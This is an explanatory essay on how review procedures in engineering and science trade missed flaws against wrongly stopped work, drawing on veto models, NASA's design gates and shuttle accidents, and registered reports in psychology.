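# How engineering and science build criticism into projects without stalling them

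## What review is for and how it can stall work

In a review, people who did not make a piece of work examine it before others rely on it. Engineers go over a design before a factory builds it, programmers read one another's changes before users receive them, and journal editors send manuscripts to specialists before publishing them. A review procedure is a set of rules for who may criticise the work, when, on what grounds, and with what effect. These rules differ a good deal between fields, and they matter because reviewers make mistakes too.

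Review can fail in two ways. A false pass is flawed work that review lets through. A false stop is sound work that reviewers reject, that its authors abandon under criticism, or that review delays until it is no longer useful. False passes tend to come to light when a bridge cracks or a program crashes, but false stops mostly stay hidden because nobody builds what was rejected and learns that it would have worked. An organisation can therefore add a reviewer after every failure and never see the false stops that the extra reviewers cause.

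Three more terms recur in every field. A gate is a scheduled point where someone must judge a project ready before it enters its next phase. A blocking objection, unlike advice that the author may decline, stops the work until someone answers it. The decision owner is the person or body that hears the critics and then decides whether work proceeds.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, ask how to criticize work without stalling it because they have few agreed tests of whether a proposal works, so objections are easy to raise and hard to settle. If reviewers misjudge a proposal, they could let an unsafe system into use or stop work on a method that would have made a system safe.

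### What a veto costs

In the model in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), each evaluator approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂. If two evaluators must both approve, a good project gets through with probability p₁². If either can approve it alone, the probability is p₁(2 − p₁), which is higher. The same formulas hold for bad projects, with p₂ in place of p₁. Adding a second evaluator with a veto therefore always reduces the chance of approving a bad project and increases the chance of rejecting a good one.

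The effect grows quickly with numbers. Suppose that each of k reviewers can veto, and that each wrongly objects to sound work with probability q, independently of the others. Sound work then passes with probability (1 − q)^k. Suppose also that each reviewer catches a real flaw with probability 0.4, and leave aside the chance that someone stops flawed work for a mistaken reason. With q = 0.1 the results are these:

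| Reviewers with a veto | Sound work that passes | Flawed work that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 73% | 22% |
| 5 | 59% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.6% |

Going from one reviewer to five stops 52 more out of 100 flawed projects and 31 more out of 100 sound ones, which looks like a reasonable trade. Going from five to ten stops only 7 more flawed projects and another 24 sound ones. If sound and flawed projects are equally common, the second five reviewers are worth adding only where approving a flawed project does more than about three times the harm of stopping a sound one. This is surely the case for a passenger aircraft, but probably not for a cheap experiment.

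Sah and Stiglitz give a way to decide whether a project should need approval from one reviewer or two, which is to ask whether projects that split the reviewers are worth doing on average. If they are, one approval should be enough, because the second veto does net harm. Otherwise, both approvals should be required. The answer depends on how common bad projects are, how much they lose compared with what good ones gain, and how skilled the reviewers are.

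A catch rate of 0.4 is, if anything, too high. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each test paper and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper, and short training courses barely helped. At that rate, five independent reviewers would all miss a given flaw about 18% of the time.

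False stops are harder to measure, because someone has to know which work was sound. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the organisers gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees without telling either. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected by chance. Each committee accepted around 200 papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted. Only 99 papers were accepted by both committees and 302 by at least one, so accepting every paper that either committee approved would have produced a list three times as long as requiring both to agree.

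The organisers accepted any split paper with one acceptance unless it had a "fatal flaw". They rejected only four on that ground, so most of the negative verdicts did not rest on anything the organisers regarded as fatal. However, conferences also rank papers by interest, and many of the split papers were borderline. Treating the borderline cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%.

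Citations offer a rougher check. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the sociologist Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 articles submitted to three leading medical journals. The 62 accepted articles earned more citations on average than the rejected articles that were published elsewhere. Yet the 14 most cited articles had all been rejected, 12 of them by editors who never sent them to reviewers. Evidence from ecology is more favorable to journals' decisions. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected papers later gained only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually accepted them. Both results are consistent with reviewers being right on average and doing worst with unusual work, though citation counts are a poor measure of soundness.

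### Advice, shared blind spots and delay

The table assumes that a single objection stops the work. Suppose instead that the five reviewers only advise, and that a decision owner rules correctly on 80% of valid objections and 80% of mistaken ones. Each reviewer's chance of stopping sound work then falls from 10% to 2%, and of stopping flawed work from 40% to 32%. With all five reviewers, 90% of sound work passes, up from 59%, but the share of flawed work that passes also rises, from 8% to about 15%.

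Deciding by vote works less well. If two objections out of five are needed to stop the work, 92% of sound work passes, but so does 34% of flawed work. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) states the general rule that in a committee of fixed size, requiring more consensus for approval reduces bad approvals only by rejecting more good projects. The decision owner can do better than a vote because an objection comes with reasons that someone can check, whereas the evaluators in the economists' model pass on only a verdict. The outcome then depends on the owner's judgement, and if the owner dismisses every objection, the review has no effect.

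The other, weaker assumption is that reviewers catch flaws independently of one another. Suppose that no reviewer can see one flaw in five, and that each reviewer catches half of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 40% of flaws on average, but five reviewers together now miss 22% instead of 8%, and ten miss 20%. After the first few, each additional reviewer catches almost no new flaws but still adds false stops.

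A classic experiment on software suggests that such overlap is common. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million random test cases. Individually, 23 of the versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Four programmers had made the same subtle error about comparing angles. The students were writing code rather than reviewing it, but the likely explanation, that the hard parts of a problem are hard for everyone, also applies to reviewers.

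Agreement among three AI reviewers may be weaker evidence than agreement among three people, because AI models may share more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three language models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models shared more of their errors. Neither study tested the models as reviewers, and newer models have since replaced many of those involved.

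Waiting for review also reduces the value of work. If five reviewers take two weeks each, in sequence, and the work loses 3% of its value every week, sound work that passes all five keeps 74% of its original value. Combined with the 59% chance of passing, the procedure keeps about 44% of the value of sound work. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes evidence of such delays from a research programme on how organisations deliver software. Its 2019 research linked approval by outside boards or senior managers to slower delivery, and found no sign that more formal outside review went with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also led teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which tend to carry more risk. These associations across organisations cannot prove that outside approval caused the problems, but they are evidence against the idea that slower checks are safer.

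### Late flaws and early ideas

The usual argument for early review is that flaws cost more to fix the longer they stay in a project. This makes sense, because one wrong sentence in a requirements document can spread into hundreds of lines of code and into the tests and manuals that go with them. The figures people cite for the added cost are the weak part of the argument.

One popular set of figures, from the software textbook author Roger Pressman, puts the cost of fixing an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric* traces the claim to 1981 course notes credited to an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The newsletter Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021) describes a search by Laurent Bossavit, who concluded that the institute, if it existed, was an internal training programme and did no research. *Early-Stage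 Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) still cites a similar "1-10-100 rule", though it adds that the principle needs to be tested for annotation.

Better-documented figures exist for spacecraft and aircraft. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates that a requirements error that would cost 1 unit to fix immediately costs 3 to 8 units in design, 21 to 78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. The range for operation is so wide that it could support almost any policy, and one of the three methods behind the estimates used a hypothetical project.

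Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) reviewed this literature in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* and found that nearly every citation led back to one 1981 book by the engineer Barry Boehm or to related work. They found only nine sources with data from real projects, and the raw data for most of these are no longer available. They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Fixing a requirements error took a median of 13 minutes at the requirements review, 10 minutes in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing, and the differences were not statistically significant. The only increase that stood out across all the comparisons was threefold.

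This is the best data on the question, but it has limits. All 171 projects used the same disciplined development method, which the employer of two of the authors promotes. Most were small, with medians of six people and 61 days. The records stop before delivery, where the older sources put the largest costs, and they do not separate serious errors from trivial ones. Menzies and colleagues claim only that the effect is not universal. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) predicts that the rise will be steepest when an error has reached a system's architecture, contracts or stored data, but presents this as a judgement, not a measured result. That seems about right. It is reasonable to review early the few decisions that everything else will depend on, but the evidence does not justify budgeting as if late fixes cost 100 times as much.

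Early review is more likely to reject sound ideas, because new ideas are vague and give critics little to check. Critics can mostly object only that an idea might not work, which is true of every new idea, including the good ones. If vagueness raises q, the chance in the earlier calculation that a reviewer blocks a sound idea, from 0.1 to 0.3, five reviewers with vetoes let through only 17% of sound ideas. Critics may therefore do most good by advising at first and getting the power to block an idea only once it is definite enough to check.

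### Six choices

Every review procedure has to settle six questions, whether or not anyone writes the answers down.

1. When does criticism count? Spacecraft builders hold gates between phases, and some journals review a study's plan before any results exist. Elsewhere critics may speak at any time, including after the work is finished.
2. Who gives it? Reviewers may be colleagues, outsiders or rivals. Their skill sets the catch rate, and the differences between them decide how far their blind spots overlap.
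3. What counts as an objection? "I am not convinced" and "step four is false" are very different grounds for stopping something. NeurIPS let only a fatal flaw override a committee's yes.
4. Who must show what? Either the author must prove the work sound, or the critic must prove it flawed. When neither can, whoever carries the burden loses.
5. Who decides? It may be each critic, through a veto, or a vote, or a decision owner, who may or may not be one of the critics.
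6. How does the matter close? There may be a deadline, a test whose result both sides accept, or a ruling. Without any of these an objection can stay open until the author gives up, and that too is a false stop.

Quick rejection, which met 12 of the 14 most cited articles in Siler's study, shows how the answers combine. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes a single editor deciding fast, often from the title, the abstract and a brief look, on grounds such as novelty and fit that nobody has defined objectively. That editor is both critic and decision owner, and the burden lies with the author. Editors of the same journal who screen the same papers agree only modestly. The practice has the sensible purpose of saving reviewers' scarce time, and its false stops are often reversible. Other journals eventually published 757 of the 946 articles that the study's three journals had rejected.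 By contrast, an engineering team whose only sponsor cancels its project seldom has another to try.

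## Staged design reviews in aerospace

Cancelled spacecraft are seldom revived, and flawed ones cannot be repaired cheaply after launch. NASA therefore assesses each project in a series of reviews, each with written entrance and success criteria, which are the conditions for holding the review and for passing it. NASA (2023) lists these criteria in NPR 7123.1D, its rulebook for systems engineering. The agency recommends the lists but expects each project to adapt them, and a project that uses them unchanged is supposed to justify that choice.

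### One telescope and its gates

The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, an infrared observatory that NASA started in 2016, illustrates the sequence. Its first gate was a mission concept review, where the team has to show that the mission is needed and that at least one way of doing it is feasible. Alternatives are still welcome at this stage, and the cost estimate can be rough. A system requirements review then establishes what the spacecraft must do, and a system definition review establishes how its functions will be divided among its parts. Reviewers judge the design in two further reviews after these.

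| | Preliminary design review | Critical design review |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to hold the review | "A preliminary design that can be shown to meet all technical requirements" | "A baselined detailed design that can be shown to meet all technical requirements" |
| Fit to requirements | "expected to meet the requirements at an acceptable level of risk" | "expected to meet the requirements with adequate margins" |
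| Unfinished work | "Technical trade studies are mostly complete" | "The product verification and product validation requirements and plans are complete" |
| Technology and parts | New technology is ready "or backup options exist" | Electronic parts "have been selected, and planned testing and delivery will support build schedules" |

At the preliminary review, the team may still be using trade studies to choose between alternative designs, and reviewers mainly ask whether this is the right design. By the critical review, the design is "baselined", which means that nobody may change it without formal approval, and reviewers ask whether a factory could start building from it. Both reviews consider manufacturability, but the criteria for the critical review no longer cover the choice of design, so a critic who would have preferred another kind of telescope has little basis for objecting.

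The Roman Space Telescope had its preliminary design review in 2019. In 2020, *Assessments of Major NASA Projects*, the US Government Accountability Office's annual audit for Congress, reported that the project team had assessed 23 technologies and judged three not yet mature. NASA let the project go ahead. Roman moved on to its critical design review in September 2021 with one important part, an optical prism, still unproven, and the team finished proving it in 2022.

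Three more gates follow. At the system integration review, the team shows that the separate parts and their test results are good enough to start assembling the spacecraft. The operational readiness review covers the ground equipment, staff and procedures as well as the spacecraft. At the final gate, the flight readiness review, the most senior officials determine whether the rocket and spacecraft are ready, as AccuWeather describes for a recent Moon mission.

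### What becomes of an objection

A reviewer who finds a problem at one of these gates puts it in writing, usually as a request for action that describes the concern, proposes what the project should do and gives the reason. Whoever runs the review can merge the request with similar ones or reject it. Each accepted request gets an owner on the project and a due date. The owner replies in writing, and the record shows whether the team changed the design, produced an analysis that answered the concern, or accepted the risk.

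NASA wants projects to settle requests from lower-level reviews with either the person who made the request or the designated technical authority, an engineer or safety official outside the project's chain of command. The critic therefore normally sees the answer, but the technical authority can settle the matter if no answer satisfies the critic, so one person cannot hold up a project indefinitely.

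An open request does not automatically block the next gate. The entrance criteria for the design reviews require that the project has resolved earlier requests "or a timely closure plan exists for those remaining open". The success criteria treat undecided details of the design in the same way. This is conditional approval, in which work continues as long as there is a plan and a date for resolving the objection. By the system acceptance review, which comes before delivery, the project must have closed the requests and resolved the undecided details. An objection that only made approval conditional in the design phase can therefore block the project before launch.

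Conditional approval keeps one prism from holding up a whole spacecraft, but it works only if someone is willing to enforce the conditions. The 2022 edition of GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* notes that NASA makes projects report regularly on their requests for action, along with the spare mass and power left in the design. A growing backlog of unanswered requests is a warning sign, just as a steady increase in the spacecraft's mass is.

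The Power and Propulsion Element, a module for a planned space station near the Moon called Gateway, is a less reassuring case than Roman. It held its preliminary design review in November 2021 with none of its nine critical technologies mature, including a new electric thruster. According to the 2023 edition of GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects*, NASA later examined the thruster's risks and concluded that there was no backup. The module therefore went ahead without meeting the standard criterion, which requires either ready technology or an alternative. NASA paused Gateway in March 2026, citing hardware and schedule problems and a new plan for a Moon base, so it is hard to tell how much harm the decision to go ahead did.

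### Who advises and who decides

At most of these gates, the critics sit on a Standing Review Board, a group of experts from outside the project. NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) says the board may make recommendations, but its members "do not impose requirements on, make decisions for, or direct the program or project". Senior managers approve the board's chair, members and terms of reference. Before each review, the chair, the project manager and the technical team agree on the agenda and the success criteria, so the board cannot introduce a new standard during the review.

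At each Key Decision Point, one official decides whether a project can enter its next phase. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), NASA's associate administrator decides for projects above $2 billion, and the head of the relevant directorate decides for those between $365 million and $2 billion. The official can approve the next phase, approve it with actions to complete, send the project back for more work, or end it. The most important of these decisions, Key Decision Point C, comes after the preliminary design review. At that point NASA commits to a cost and a launch date, and Congress measures the project against them from then on.

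Before NASA adopted the single board in 2007, several parts of the agency sent their own review boards. The boards' work overlapped, and the reviewers sometimes outnumbered the people on the project. Answering them all took time from the work under review. The extra boards probably found little that was new, because similar reviewers tend to miss the same things. The standing board keeps the same core members from one review to the next and adds specialists as needed. The core members do not have to relearn the project each time, and they can remember what the team promised at the last review. However, people who endorsed a design at one review may be slow to oppose it at the next.

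### Drawings, cost and delay

GAO has long considered a critical design review well timed if the project has released at least 90% of its engineering drawings by then. It uses drawings as the measure because they are how engineers tell a factory what to make. GAO based the figure on studies of product development that linked meeting it to fewer design changes and manufacturing problems later.

Most NASA projects miss the 90% standard for drawings. In GAO's 2022 figures, three of 14 projects had reached it, and the average was about 70%. Eleven of the 14 had since needed more drawings than they expected at the review, and the average increase was 23%, up from 18% in 2020. NASA objects that the standard dates from before computerised drawings. The 2023 edition gave no figure for the whole portfolio. GAO has since turned to how leading companies design, test and produce in repeated cycles, with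 no single review marking the end of design.

Six projects whose drawing results GAO reported allow a rough check of the benchmark. The figures below compare each project's original cost and schedule commitments with its January 2023 estimates.

| Project | Drawings released by critical review | Growth in total cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Launch System (Moon rocket) | 90% or more | 30% | 48 months |
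| NISAR (radar satellite) | 90% or more | 29% | 25 months |
| SWOT (ocean satellite) | 90% or more | 7% | 8 months |
| VIPER (lunar rover) | 75% | 15% | 12 months |
| Roman | 71.5% | 10% | 7 months |
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator (quiet supersonic aircraft) | 37% | 26% | 16 months |

The three that met the benchmark did no better than the three that missed it. Six projects are far too few to refute the benchmark, and much of the trouble had little to do with drawings. VIPER was delayed by extra tests that NASA ordered on the lander that was to carry it. Other evidence supports GAO's benchmark. In 2020, the four projects whose lists of drawings had grown most after the review, among them the James Webb Space Telescope and the Orion crew capsule, had all missed the 90% mark. The supersonic aircraft, which had the fewest drawings ready, first flew in October 2025, more than three and a half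 years late. Unfinished drawings are probably a sign of later redesign, but redesign is only one of many things that make a spacecraft late.

NASA's wider record is mixed. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reviewed 53 major projects since 2009 and found that 30 had kept development cost growth below 15%, the point at which NASA must notify Congress. The other 23 had not, although gates were part of the system for all of them. Three projects in Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, made up almost half of the total overrun. GAO reports that most of the 18 projects in development had no new delay or overrun in the year to early 2026. Their combined overrun still rose from $4.4 billion to nearly $4.7 billion, with almost three quarters of it due to Orion, and their combined delay reached 14 years.

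Nobody has a comparable set of spacecraft built without gates, so these figures cannot show how much the gates helped. They also leave out good projects that NASA wrongly turned away, because GAO tracks only the ones it pursued. GAO has repeatedly advised NASA's leaders to stop approving projects with thin reserves, aggressive schedules and immature technology. Reviewers can see all three at a gate, so the problem lies at least partly with the officials who hear the criticism and approve the project anyway.

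### Who has to prove what

NASA's two worst failures of this kind each destroyed a space shuttle. The evening before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would not seal quickly enough. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but the engineers could not conclusively prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately, then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

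One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that his side had been made to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". A normal readiness review required proof that a launch was safe. The commission also found that the officials who gave the final approval had never heard of Thiokol's first recommendation. The right people had objected before the launch and on good grounds, but their objection failed because they carried the burden of proof and the decision owner was not in the conversation.

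The same reversal happened in 2003. Foam from *Columbia*'s fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers wanted military satellites to photograph the damage. Managers first wanted evidence that the pictures were needed, but the engineers could not show that the damage was dangerous without them. *Columbia* broke up during reentry, and another seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers had again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

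Both times the data were too limited to settle the matter, and shuttle managers had reasons to interpret them optimistically. The shuttle had returned safely after every earlier case of seal damage or foam strikes, so these known defects gradually came to seem acceptable.

The Columbia board therefore recommended taking control of technical requirements, and of any exceptions to them, away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. NASA now has three lines of technical authority, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine, and funds them separately from the projects they oversee. A project manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs their agreement. Disagreements go to the next level of management. To avoid stopping the project needlessly, the manager may proceed at risk in the meantime, but must tell the higher technical authority.

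Anyone on a NASA team can also register a formal dissent. A person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or declare the matter serious enough for higher management to rule on. Both sides then write down the facts and their positions, and the dispute can go as far as the administrator. NASA recently added a faster way to escalate a dissent. The dissenter gets a hearing and a ruling from someone who did not make the original decision. But a senior manager can demand proof of danger just like a junior one, so the process cannot by itself return the burden of proof to those who say it is safe to proceed.

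### Reviews by slide

The Columbia board also criticized how engineers presented their concerns. NASA had come to rely on slides in place of technical papers. One slide about the foam strike had a reassuring title about how cautious the test data were, but small type near the bottom said that the foam that hit the wing was about 640 times the volume of the pieces in the tests. A manager who read only the title would have concluded nearly the opposite of what the data supported. Two years later, members of the group that checked NASA's preparations for flying again found that engineers were still presenting some work to formal boards only as slides.

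The current entrance criteria address part of this complaint. A team must give participants the actual specifications, analyses and test plans before the review, so the slides should no longer be the only record. But slides are still used to report the results to management. Under the handbook, the Standing Review Board puts its conclusions into a briefing package and presents them to a series of management councils before they reach the decision authority. A serious doubt could be reduced to a minor bullet point at any of these presentations.

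### Starliner and the Artemis II heat shield

Boeing's Starliner capsule severely tested the reformed system. NASA launched two astronauts in it in June 2024 for a mission of eight to 14 days, knowing that its propulsion system had a small helium leak and that thrusters had failed on an earlier uncrewed flight. As the capsule neared the International Space Station, some of its thrusters failed and it temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre properly. A flawed spacecraft had passed its readiness reviews. Starliner's programme used its own adapted life cycle, so the case is not a pure test of the standard gates, but the warning signs were similar to those seen before the reforms.

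NASA made the next decision differently, in effect requiring Starliner to be shown safe before anyone rode in it again. After studying the flight data and running ground tests, NASA brought Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in another company's capsule in March 2025. Starliner landed without trouble, but nobody could have been confident of that beforehand, so refusing to fly the crew home in it was not a false stop.

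An independent team finished investigating Starliner's crewed test flight in November 2025, and in February 2026 NASA put the flight in its highest class of mishap, which also includes *Challenger* and *Columbia*. NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) reports that NASA did so because the loss of control could have led to something much worse, although nobody was hurt. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the hardware and also "overarching programmatic objectives", as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *NASA Releases Starliner CFT Investigation Report* (2026), meaning the wish to have two companies able to carry crews. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* carries a statement in which Boeing pointed to technical fixes and cultural changes since the flight. Twenty years after *Columbia*, technical authorities and a dissent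 process were in place, but the wider aims of a programme could still outweigh engineering doubts.

The argument over the Artemis II heat shield is harder to judge. When the Orion capsule returned from its first, uncrewed trip around the Moon in 2022, its heat shield had unexpectedly shed charred material. NASA (2024) investigated and decided to keep the shield already attached to the next capsule, which would carry four astronauts. Critics wanted a new material or another uncrewed flight. One critic told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, but still thought the risk was too high.

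The most persistent critic was Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist who had left NASA. In January 2026 Isaacman invited him to a half-day review of the evidence with the agency's engineers. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that Isaacman expressed "full confidence" in the shield afterwards. But he had accepted the plan to fly before the discussion began, according to the account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. The meeting could therefore inform and perhaps reassure the critics, but was unlikely to change the decision. Camarda was not reassured. In Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, he compares the reasoning on display with the reasoning that led to the *Challenger* disaster.

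Artemis II splashed down safely on April 10, 2026. *It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right* (Gioino, 2026) described the mission as a success "despite faulty heat shield". One safe landing is only weak evidence that the critics were wrong, because the risk in dispute was small. Suppose that a critic had put the chance of a fatal failure at 1 in 20 and NASA had put it at 1 in 1,000. A safe landing was then 95% likely by the critic's estimate and 99.9% likely by NASA's. Someone who had found the two estimates equally believable before the flight should now favour NASA's by about 51 to 49. The condition of the shield after the flight is much better evidence, because engineers can compare the damage with what each side's analysis predicted.

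## Registered reports: review before the results exist

A NASA review board sees a design before anyone builds it, but reviewers for scientific journals usually read a study after it is finished, when it is too late to improve the design and they can already see the results. Editors and reviewers tend to prefer clear, positive findings, so researchers have a reason to leave out tests that failed or to rewrite their hypotheses to fit the data. Journals may never publish a sound study that finds no effect, which is a false stop, while they publish a lucky result from a weak study.

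In a registered report, the main review happens before the study. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, trace the idea to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who proposed in 1966 that research be judged by its procedures alone. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe an early version that a parapsychology journal introduced in the mid-1970s. The modern format began in 2013 at a few journals, including *Cortex*, where Chambers helped found it. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, count more than 300 journals that now offer the format, most of them in psychology.

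### The two stages

Suppose a team wants to know whether a short nap improves memory for a list of words. At Stage 1, before collecting any data, it submits its question, its hypotheses and the theory behind them, its methods, and its analysis plan. Reviewers might point out that 40 volunteers are too few to detect a realistic effect. They might also notice that people who nap rest as well as sleep, so the study needs a second group that rests awake. The team can still act on both comments. Reviewers also check that the analysis plan is specific enough to stop the team from later picking whichever analysis gives the most pleasing answer. Some journals consider whether the question is important, while others consider only whether it is scientifically valid.

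When the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the study whatever it finds, provided that the team follows the approved plan and draws conclusions that fit the evidence. The team then runs the study and, at Stage 2, adds the results and a discussion to the approved text. Reviewers check that the team kept to the plan, explained any departures, and drew conclusions that follow from the data. They may not reopen the theory, hypotheses or methods, for example by demanding longer naps if naps made no difference, and the editor may not reject the paper because of a new worry about them.

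The team may report analyses it thought of after seeing the data, as long as it labels them as such. Reviewers may suggest more analyses, but the team has to run them only if it wants to draw a conclusion that depends on them.

The promise to publish any result should not cover careless work, so journals ask authors to include outcome-neutral checks in the plan where they can. These test whether the study could answer its question, and they do not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. In the nap study, one check could be a brain recording showing that the nap group slept. Another could be that volunteers remembered some of the words but not all, because people with perfect scores have no room to improve. If nobody slept, finding no difference would not be evidence about naps, and the journal could reject the paper. The checks have to be in the plan at Stage 1, because a critic who could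 invent one later could use it to block an unwelcome result.

### Closing the argument

Researchers could have designed any study differently, so a reviewer who dislikes a result can always find a design choice to blame. The two-stage rule requires reviewers to raise such complaints before they know which side the complaints will help. It also limits how many times sound work has to pass a full review. In the earlier calculation, three reviewers with vetoes let through 73% of sound work. A second, independent review on the same grounds would reduce that to 53%.

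The burden of proof shifts from the authors to their critics between the two stages. At Stage 1, the authors have to persuade reviewers that the plan is sound. At Stage 2, a critic who wants the paper rejected has to show that the authors broke the plan, failed a check or overstated their conclusions. Everyone involved in a registered report knows in advance when the burden will shift, whereas *Challenger*'s engineers had it shifted onto them in the middle of an argument.

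The drawback is that a flaw everyone missed at Stage 1 does not normally stop publication. Chambers and Tzavella advise reviewers to mention such a flaw, but the authors usually only have to discuss it in the paper. It can stop publication only in the rare case that editor, authors and reviewers all agree the plan contained a severe error. NASA could not work like this, because a known flaw in a spacecraft can kill its crew. The policy is workable for a journal because readers find the flaw described next to the result and can discount the result accordingly.

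Editors seem to keep their promise to publish studies whose plans they approved. As of 2022, Chambers had seen no Stage 2 rejections at three journals where he handled registered reports. Reviewers do sometimes re-evaluate the approved plan. Registered Reports Community Feedback's *PCI RR (Peer Community In Registered Reports)* collects anonymous answers from people who have used Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews these papers independently of any journal. Of the 13 authors who answered its questions about Stage 2, five said that reviewers or the editor had re-evaluated parts of the approved plan to a minor extent, one said to a major extent, and four said not at all. None of the 13 felt pressed to run analyses they thought invalid or unnecessary.

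The authors' side of the bargain, following the plan, looks weaker. Peter Clayson and colleagues analyzed research that records the brain's electrical activity, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. They found 385 registered studies, 92 of which had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers fully followed the plan. The count mixes registered reports with plain preregistration, in which researchers file a plan but no journal reviews it or promises to publish the results. Syed and Frankenhuis say that reviewers rarely check plain preregistrations, so registered reports may do better, but the combined figure cannot show whether they do. Readers also can't always check a paper against its plan. In 2018 only half of 70 journals with the format required authors to make the approved plan public, though Chambers and Tzavella later found that 87% of 213 journals did.

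### Fewer positive results

If ordinary journals hold back negative results, registered reports should contain more of them. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, and the data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

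Bias in ordinary publishing is one explanation for the gap, but there are at least two others. Authors who know that a journal will publish whatever they find may test riskier ideas, which fail more often. The format may also attract unusually careful researchers, who would have reported their failures anyway. Replications of doubtful earlier studies are a less likely explanation, since the gap was about as large for original research as for replications.

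Riskier hypotheses could explain much of the gap between the two groups, but not the ordinary papers' 96%. Suppose researchers test each hypothesis once and report every result. Suppose also that their studies detect a real effect 90% of the time, a standard some journals set for registered reports, and find a nonexistent effect 5% of the time. If a share t of the hypotheses is true, the share of positive results is 0.9t + 0.05(1 − t). The registered reports' 44% then corresponds to t = 0.46, so a little under half of their hypotheses were true. No value of t gives 96%, because only 90% of the results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. Unless almost all the hypotheses in the ordinary papers were true and the studies were almost certain to detect the effects, somebody was leaving out or reshaping negative results.

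Other comparisons find smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice*, a comparison of preregistered and other psychology studies, cites two earlier counts that pooled registered reports with plain preregistration. Positive results made up 64% of the pooled studies in one count, against 79% in the comparison group, and 48% against 66% in the other. A 2025 recount by Liu and colleagues left out replications and found positive results in 63% of registered reports and 86% of ordinary papers. Syed and Frankenhuis cite it with caution, because Liu's team recorded only 89% of the registered reports as preregistered, when by definition all of them are. The direction of the difference is fairly certain because all four comparisons agree on it, but its size is uncertain, with gaps ranging from 15 to 52 percentage points.

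### Whether the studies are better

More negative results would be of little use if they came from worse studies. The best evidence on quality comes from the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate papers from a set of 29 published registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each researcher rated one registered report and one matched paper, in random order.

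The raters scored eight criteria after reading only the introduction and methods, seven more after reading the results, and four on the paper as a whole. Registered reports averaged higher on all 19. The differences were large for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but the difference in novelty was so small that ordinary papers might be slightly more novel.

Comparing papers by the same lead author partly rules out the explanation that careful people simply prefer the format, but a researcher may still save the best-planned project for a registered report. The team could only partly hide the format from raters, although raters who were neutral or sceptical about it gave similar verdicts. The novelty scores offer no sign that early review favours safe, dull projects. But the raters saw only published papers, so they could not assess any false stops, which would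 be among the ideas that reviewers turned down at Stage 1 or that authors never submitted because the format did not suit them.

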